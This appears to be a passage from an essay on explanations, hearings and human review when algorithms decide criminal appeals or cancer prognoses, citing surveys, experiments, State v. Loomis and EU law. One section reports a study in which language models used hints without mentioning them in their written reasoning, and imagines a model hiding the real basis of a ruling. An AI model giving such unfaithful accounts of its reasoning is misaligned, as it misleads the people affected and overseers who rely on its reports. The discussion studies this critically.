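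Suppose a man is on death row because two witnesses said he left the victim's house at night. He appeals, and produces a city record showing that the street lamp outside was broken. An algorithm rejects his appeal, and it could output any of three explanations. A description of its computation would be that it put the chance of an unsound conviction at 4 per cent, mainly because there were two witness statements and nobody had withdrawn either. A justification of the ruling would be that a court should uphold a verdict if a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, and that a jury could reasonably believe two witnesses. An answer to the man's argument would be that the broken lamp makes no difference, because the porch light was on.

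The answer is the most useful to him, because he can reply to it. If he can show that the house had no power that night, the ruling needs a better reason or has to change. He also needs the justification to know what he would have to prove. The description may mean little to him, but his lawyer could use it to find that both statements came from the same neighbour, whom the police had interviewed twice.

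Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, point out that people need information to understand a decision, to decide whether to challenge it, and to have grounds for the challenge. They cite a study of social media users who challenged decisions about their posts and complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no human to turn to. They also cite research which found that people think an appeal is fairer when someone new decides it. People would presumably think an appeal less fair if an algorithm reviewed its own decision.

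The man with the street lamp needs to know how the algorithm used his evidence, but some AI systems for courts can give only a general explanation of how they work. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes this kind of explanation from a specific explanation of one output. Its example of the general kind comes from ADELE, a system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria that can predict the outcome of a case but can't explain how it arrived at a particular prediction.

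Metikoš and van Domselaar also ask whether courts should use a system that people can understand even if it is less accurate. An innocent prisoner might have good reason to want this. Suppose an opaque algorithm frees 60 of every 100 innocent appellants and one that people can follow frees 50. If nobody can effectively challenge the opaque one, the second is better for the innocent when:

share of its mistakes that people can correct × 50 > 10

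So if the explanations allow more than 10 of the 50 people it wrongly rejects to prove their case, it frees more innocent people overall. This advantage disappears if the court doesn't let them respond.

A prognosis calls for a different mix of reasons than a decision does. Suppose PiPS-B predicts that a woman with advanced cancer has weeks to live. She needs a reason to believe the prediction, and the model's mixed record gives her a modest one. She doesn't need a justification in the way the prisoner does, because nobody has decided anything about her.

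She might object that she has started eating again. Her doctor could answer that her new steroid tablets often restore appetite for a while without slowing the cancer. Without that answer, she could reasonably conclude that the prediction was out of date. She doesn't need to know how PiPS-B computed the prediction, but her doctor does, because loss of appetite is one of the model's inputs. If the steroids are hiding that symptom, the model may now overestimate how long she will live.

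The prisoner and the patient both know something that may be missing from the record, and a hearing lets them say it. Some patients, like the 92-year-old woman in the PiPS2 interviews, don't want a prognosis at all, and they need someone to listen when they say so.

### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

Anyone can look up the weights that PiPS-B uses. A language model's computation is far too complex to follow, but the model can write a description, a justification and an answer that may all sound convincing. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether a case has a basis in law and then gives specific reasons for its assessment.

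Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows how the system actually reached its output. An unfaithful explanation may still be plausible. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested two models for faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time.

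Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more faithful. But the result shows that a model can write out its reasoning at length and leave out something that changed its answer. In an appeal, the equivalent of the hint might be a note in the file that three earlier courts had rejected the prisoner's case. The model could follow those courts without saying so and write several pages about the porch light instead, so the prisoner might refute all its stated reasons and still lose.

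A stated reason can be good even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it isn't what led the model to its ruling. If the porch light really was on, that fact supports the ruling, just as a correct proof is no worse if the mathematician guessed the result first. Cox explains why people might still want to know the reasons that decided the case. If the stated reasons are different, someone else with the same facts in their favour could get a different ruling, and nobody could use the published reasons to predict the next one. The prisoner also can't challenge the real reasons if he doesn't know them.

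Researchers can partly check a model's stated reasons without understanding its computation, by running the same appeal many times with one detail changed. If the model's explanation gives the porch light as the deciding factor, but the ruling stays the same when the light is off, the stated reason made no difference. If removing the note about earlier courts changes the ruling, the note was an influence missing from the explanation.

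The same method could show whether a hearing is genuine. A court could run each case through the algorithm with and without the prisoner's statement and count how often the ruling changed. If it never changed in thousands of cases, the hearing would be a sham. Chen and colleagues warn that a state could use long hearings and false explanations to make an algorithm seem fair. Lind's students felt better treated when they were heard, even too late to affect the decision, which suggests that this might work. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor test of whether a court listens. An algorithm that changed its ruling whenever someone objected would be no better than one that never did, because guilty prisoners would object too.

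### Judges and doctors are opaque too

The reasons people give can be just as unfaithful to how they actually decided. In the simulated war crimes appeal, sympathy seems to have swayed the judges, but they never mentioned it in their written reasons. A doctor who looks at a patient and thinks he has weeks to live may not know what gave her that impression. People are also harder to test than machines. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably ask a judge to decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed.

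Defenders of human judgement can reply that a judge is held to the reasons she gives. If she rules today that a broken street lamp doesn't matter, lawyers will quote that ruling when she wants to say the opposite next year. Lyons and colleagues add that people who make high-stakes decisions must often record their reasons as they go, which makes it harder to invent better ones later. These constraints are real, but they affect what a judge can write more than her actual reasons for deciding. A court could also require an algorithm to follow its own earlier rulings, and could check this more easily than it could with a judge.

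Cox argues that even an honest and sensible judge will often give reasons other than the ones that decided the case. She starts from normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known.

In her example, a self-driving car is heading for a crowded junction. A bystander hacks into it and steers it into a cyclist, who sues the bystander for his injuries. The judge thinks two views are equally likely to be right. One is that saving the public is a complete defence. The other is that the bystander must still compensate the cyclist, because she used him as a mere means of saving others. Each view implies that ruling the other way would be a serious and obvious mistake.

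Cox says it would be rational for the judge to flip a coin, but the judge can't admit this in his ruling. The case has a clear answer on both views, so a ruling that gave a coin toss as its reason would be wrong on either. He therefore writes an opinion defending whichever side the coin favoured. The opinion may contain a good legal argument, but it doesn't describe how he made the decision. Cox thinks the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one view, or breaks the tie by asking which mistake would do less harm.

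If she is right, people who want the true reasons for a decision have no grounds to prefer a human judge, even a well-behaved one. This doesn't show that the machine is better, since both may fail to give those reasons.

The argument seems weaker when the choice is between life and death. A judge who can't decide whether the law permits an execution would do better to delay it than to flip a coin, because she can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken execution. She can also give this reason openly without defeating her purpose, because the US Supreme Court has held since the 1970s that the finality of death calls for greater reliability in deciding who should be sentenced to it.

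Normative uncertainty is also a problem for people who say that the better decision-maker, human or machine, should decide. They assume that somebody knows what a better decision would be. An engineer building a clemency algorithm has to choose in advance how much remorse should count against the cruelty of the crime, and may be as unsure about this as any governor. Cox argues that simply picking an answer is a mistake, partly because it ignores how much is at stake if the answer is wrong.

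Cox thinks the important question is how many cases one choice should settle. An algorithm applies its designers' answer to every prisoner, while governors and judges can reconsider it in each case. She thinks a general rule suits self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, but that the point of a court may be to confront hard cases. A prisoner given a complete explanation of the algorithm would know how much his remorse had counted, but he could still reasonably ask whether it should have counted for more.

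## Whether a human who reviews the machine is enough

In human review, an algorithm proposes a decision and a person has the final say. An appeal court might get a draft ruling from a language model and decide whether to adopt it, or a doctor might see a computed recommendation to stop chemotherapy before she talks to the patient. This seems to offer the algorithm's accuracy while keeping a human involved. A judge has the final say whether she reads every page of the draft or signs it between two meetings, so the arrangement doesn't guarantee careful review.

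### How many people want a combination

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, such as whether to stop a patient's therapy or release a prisoner. The table shows the average across all seven, leaving out the few respondents who didn't know.

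| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured one of the two combinations. But both combinations had lost support since 2022 for stopping therapy and releasing prisoners, and about 40 per cent of respondents now wanted only humans involved in decisions this serious. Only about 3 per cent accepted an AI stopping therapy without human oversight.

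French speakers changed their minds much more than German speakers. The share of French speakers who wanted only a human to decide about stopping therapy rose from 30 to 56 per cent, while among German speakers it rose from 28 to 32. French speakers also moved towards human-only decisions about releasing prisoners. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the technology alone doesn't explain the difference, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that the two groups' news media may have covered AI differently. The question about therapy didn't specify whether the patient would die without it.

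*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 cancer patients. Nine of the studies compared a doctor alone, an AI alone and a doctor using AI, and most patients preferred the doctor using AI. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening. Patients' trust in the AI often depended on whether their doctor endorsed it.

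Only 99 of the 2,114 patients had cancer that had spread, so the review provides little evidence about people who are dying. Hilbers and colleagues suggest that these patients may fear that a model's prediction of an early death will lead to less treatment, whatever they want. If so, having a doctor in the room will reassure them only if the doctor is willing to disagree with the model's prediction.

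Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested how the amount of work left to the human affects how fair a procedure seems. They asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of one of four procedures on a scale from 1 to 7, in three settings: police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants also rated how accurate they expected the procedure to be.

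| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who uses the algorithm but always does their own analysis too | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, with no human able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants thought the careful reviewer was the fairest. But they rated an official who usually followed the algorithm about as fair as one who did all the work, and the small difference between the two was not significant. An official who has the power to disagree, and sometimes uses it, may be enough for many people.

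Expected accuracy explained more than half of the careful reviewer's advantage over the official without an algorithm, but little of the algorithm's disadvantage. So people seem to like careful review largely because they think it gets more decisions right, but to dislike full automation mostly for other reasons. Who the human is also matters, since participants in the police setting rated an officer deciding alone (4.51) no fairer than the algorithm (4.50). None of these decisions was about life and death, and people may expect more of a reviewer when someone could die.

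### How much professionals rely on the algorithm

In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), 283 palliative care professionals, mostly in Britain, read summaries of five patients. They estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks, saw a second estimate, and could then revise their own. The second estimate always came from the two-week version of the prognostic model PiPS-B. The researchers told half of the participants this, and told the rest that it came from another clinician, who was said to be a nurse if the participant was a doctor and a doctor if not.

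Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they thought it came from the algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from a colleague. With these weights, a clinician who first said 60 per cent and then saw an estimate of 75 per cent would move to about 67 per cent for the algorithm and 65 per cent for the colleague. Participants clearly preferred the algorithm's advice, but this preference would rarely have changed what a clinician told the patient.

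The comparison also slightly favoured the algorithm. Participants in the algorithm group learned that PiPS-B had been about as accurate as a doctor or nurse in an earlier study, while the other group heard only that the advice came from a clinician. A doctor might reasonably give less weight to an unknown nurse than to a tool with a published record. Still, these professionals were not averse to the algorithm. They also didn't simply copy it, since on average they gave more than half the weight to their original opinion.

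Lawyers and police behave similarly, whatever they say about algorithms. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,019 Americans with experience in these fields estimated how likely defendants were to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate, described as coming from an experienced judge, an algorithm or a survey of people like themselves, and could change their answer. They gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge, but their final answers were as close to the judge's estimate as to the algorithm's. Seventy-nine per cent of participants gave the advice less than half the weight.

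Many participants said they distrusted algorithms. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but had changed their own predictions to match the algorithm's exactly. Another wrote that algorithms were good, but had ignored the advice completely. So asking judges whether they rely on an algorithm is a poor way to find out.

The algorithm had less influence over punishment. In another experiment, the same participants chose a prison sentence for a first offender who had admitted conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two. Participants chose sentences closer to two years when the adviser was a probation officer or the prosecutor than when it was a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to a call for leniency from someone who would normally want a harsher sentence.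 If that is right, his prosecutor's support might help a prisoner seeking clemency more than an algorithm's recommendation would.

Fewer than 3 per cent of the participants were judges, who may behave differently from the rest. Kennedy and colleagues cite a survey of 369 judges in which 65 per cent called AI a useful tool against bias but said it should never completely replace a judge's discretion. They also cite Imai and colleagues, who found that AI had little effect on judges' decisions. A judge who ignores the algorithm keeps her independence, but her decision doesn't combine human and algorithmic judgement, as some people wanted.

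In the experiments on survival and reoffending, professionals gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's. A judge who opens a file with the algorithm's draft ruling on top starts from its answer and may never form her own opinion. She would also have to do extra work to disagree, whereas participants only had to type a different number. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a busy reviewer would rely on the algorithm.

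### Why reviewing is difficult

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi doubt the claim that humans and machines decide better together than humans do alone. They call it the "Better Together Argument" and think it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They cite studies in which people readily deferred to automated systems, overlooked the systems' errors, and made decisions less accurate when they did step in. Other research they cite found that experts become complacent as easily as novices, and that training does little to prevent it.

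A judge who reviews an algorithm's rejections of appeals is likely to become complacent, because few of them are wrong. In the earlier invented example of 2,000 appeals, the algorithm rejected 1,850, including 35 from innocent people. A judge who reviewed all the rejections would see an innocent person's appeal about once in every 53 files. After agreeing with fifty draft rejections in a row, she would need unusual discipline to read the next one as if it might be wrong. Staying alert gets harder as the algorithm becomes more accurate, because its mistakes become rarer.

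Solove and Matsumi also expect reviewers to face outside pressure. A judge who departs from the algorithm will have to justify herself at length, while one who follows it probably won't. If she frees a man the algorithm rated dangerous and he kills someone, the newspapers will print the rating. If she keeps an innocent man in prison on the algorithm's advice, she can say she followed the best evidence available. A cautious judge might therefore sign rulings she doubts.

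Another problem, which they take from the researcher Ben Green, is that courts want algorithms for their consistency and humans for their flexibility. Each time a judge makes an exception, she gives up some consistency. If the law requires her to oversee the algorithm but doesn't specify when an exception is justified, she has to settle that conflict alone. She might make exceptions mainly for defendants who remind her of her own son, which would bring back the favouritism the algorithm was supposed to remove.

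These are good reasons not to assume that review works, but they don't show that it can't. Solove and Matsumi say only that nobody has yet produced a workable plan. The palliative care professionals didn't defer blindly. In the PiPS2 study, the clinicians and the algorithm often made different mistakes, so each could in principle correct the other.

### The judge's discretion in *State v. Loomis*

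American courts have had to decide how much a judge may rely on an algorithm. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he was driving the car when someone fired shots from it, which he denied. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

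Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He couldn't check how COMPAS had calculated his scores, because the company that sold it treated the method as a trade secret. He also objected that he was entitled to an individual sentence, but the scores were based on how groups of other offenders had behaved. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him and described the scores as giving the judge "more complete information".

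The judge's remaining discretion was central to that ruling. The court accepted that Loomis might have had a stronger case if the scores had determined his sentence. But a judge who knew more about him could give the scores little weight or disregard them, so Loomis could still get an individual sentence. The court therefore barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. It also said that any report containing the scores must include a warning to judges about the scores' limits, including the secrecy of the method and concerns that COMPAS might wrongly rate minority offenders as higher risk.

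This reasoning only works if judges use their discretion. If a judge always follows the scores, the secret method determines the sentence in practice, and her review doesn't answer Loomis's complaint. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but no one could check, because he couldn't forget the score and sentence Loomis again.

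The warnings that the court required may not help much. Solove and Matsumi describe an experiment in which Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave participants these warnings and found that they had "no significant effect" on decisions. This is not surprising, because a warning that a score may be unreliable doesn't tell a judge whether the score is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

### What European law requires

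Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law permits with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still give their own point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

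The word "solely" seems to give organisations a reason to add a human who does nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning might cover a hospital that refused treatment whenever a patient's score fell below a threshold, but the court ruled only on credit.

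A criminal appeal would fall under a separate EU directive on criminal justice rather than Article 22. The directive bans fully automated decisions that seriously harm someone unless a law allows them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. No EU country has the death penalty, so a European court would face the question in a case about a long prison sentence.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research the facts and apply the law, and many medical devices that use AI. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with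 the necessary training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In October 2026, a European patient or defendant could rely on the older privacy and criminal justice rules but not yet on the oversight duty.

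Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to examine each case again. A hospital could presumably comply by having a trained doctor monitor the system and be able to stop it, even if she never looks at most patients' files. That may be sensible for software that sorts thousands of scans, but most people probably imagine much more when they hear that a human oversees the decision to stop someone's treatment.

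### A reviewer who signs without looking

Suppose a judge receives forty draft rulings a day from an accurate algorithm and signs them all without opening the files. Whether this wrongs a prisoner whose appeal she rejects, and what would put it right, depends on why he wanted a human to decide.

If he wanted a human because he thought a human would be more accurate, he has been misled, since the judge added nothing. But he may not be worse off. A reviewer makes the decisions more accurate overall only if:

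algorithm's error rate × share of its errors she corrects > (1 − algorithm's error rate) × share of its correct decisions she spoils

If the algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if the share of errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. Suppose she reads every file, corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions. In 1,000 cases she would correct 40 mistakes and introduce 45, so the court would make fewer mistakes if she signed the algorithm's drafts without changing them. An innocent prisoner might still want her to read the files, because he cares about some of those mistakes far more than others. If several courts all sign drafts from the same algorithm, he also loses the advantage of having more than one court look at his case.

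Review is more likely to help when the algorithm is weak. PiPS-B was wrong for 39 per cent of patients in PiPS2, so a reviewer needs to correct its errors at only about 1.6 times the rate at which she changes correct predictions to wrong ones. Even so, clinicians who replaced every PiPS-B prediction with their own would have corrected 229 errors and introduced 225 new ones. The reviewer would have to know when to overrule the algorithm, which is harder than roughly matching its accuracy.

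Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore ask for evidence that the reviewer's changes do more good than harm. A hospital can get this by recording each change and how long the patient then lives. A court could slip in old cases in which later evidence proved the prisoner innocent, each with a draft that wrongly rejects his appeal, and count how many of these errors the judge catches. It would also need to include correct drafts, because otherwise a judge who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

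If the prisoner wanted a human because he thinks a person owes him attention, the judge's signature gives him very little of what he wanted. Susienka thinks a judge owes a defendant consideration of what the ruling means for him, and this judge hasn't given it. The prisoner might even prefer an openly automated ruling, since it at least wouldn't give the false impression that somebody had thought about him. Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision are also harder to answer if the right secures only a signature.

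The signature does make someone answerable. The prisoner's family can name the judge who upheld the sentence, and where judges are elected, voters can remove her. But she made no judgement about his case, so she can only answer for neglecting it. To give him the respect he wanted, she would have to read his file, know that she was free to reject the draft, and be willing to tell him that the decision was hers. She could still agree with the algorithm every time, as long as she had considered each case. Solove and Matsumi cite research suggesting that automation can weaken people's sense of responsibility, so even a judge who reads the file may feel that the algorithm made the decision.

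If the prisoner wanted reasons and a hearing, the problem is that nobody has replied to him. Suppose his appeal says that a witness has since admitted lying, and the draft doesn't mention it. A judge who signs the draft has no answer to give him. She could fix this by reading his objections and changing the ruling if they were good, or explaining why they weren't. This would take much less time than the full attention that respect requires, and cases without objections might need no review at all. But it wouldn't help a prisoner who didn't know what to object to, or whose lawyer missed the deadline.

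A dying patient could have the same three complaints about a doctor who, without examining her, passes on a computed recommendation to stop treatment. If she cares about accuracy, she needs a doctor who would notice that a treatable infection has worsened her test results. If she wants to feel respected, the doctor has to treat stopping treatment as their own decision about her life. If she wants reasons, the doctor has to explain why another round of chemotherapy is unlikely to help, and listen if she wants it anyway.

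A judge or doctor could meet most of these demands by studying the case and writing down a view before seeing the algorithm's, looking again if the two differed, and then answering the person's main objections herself. This resembles the procedure that participants in the fairness experiment rated highest. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out, it saves no human work, because the official does everything she would have done without the algorithm. American courts impose only a few dozen death sentences a year, so they could easily do this for capital appeals. A hospital with one palliative care doctor on duty at night might have to choose which patients' cases to review this way.
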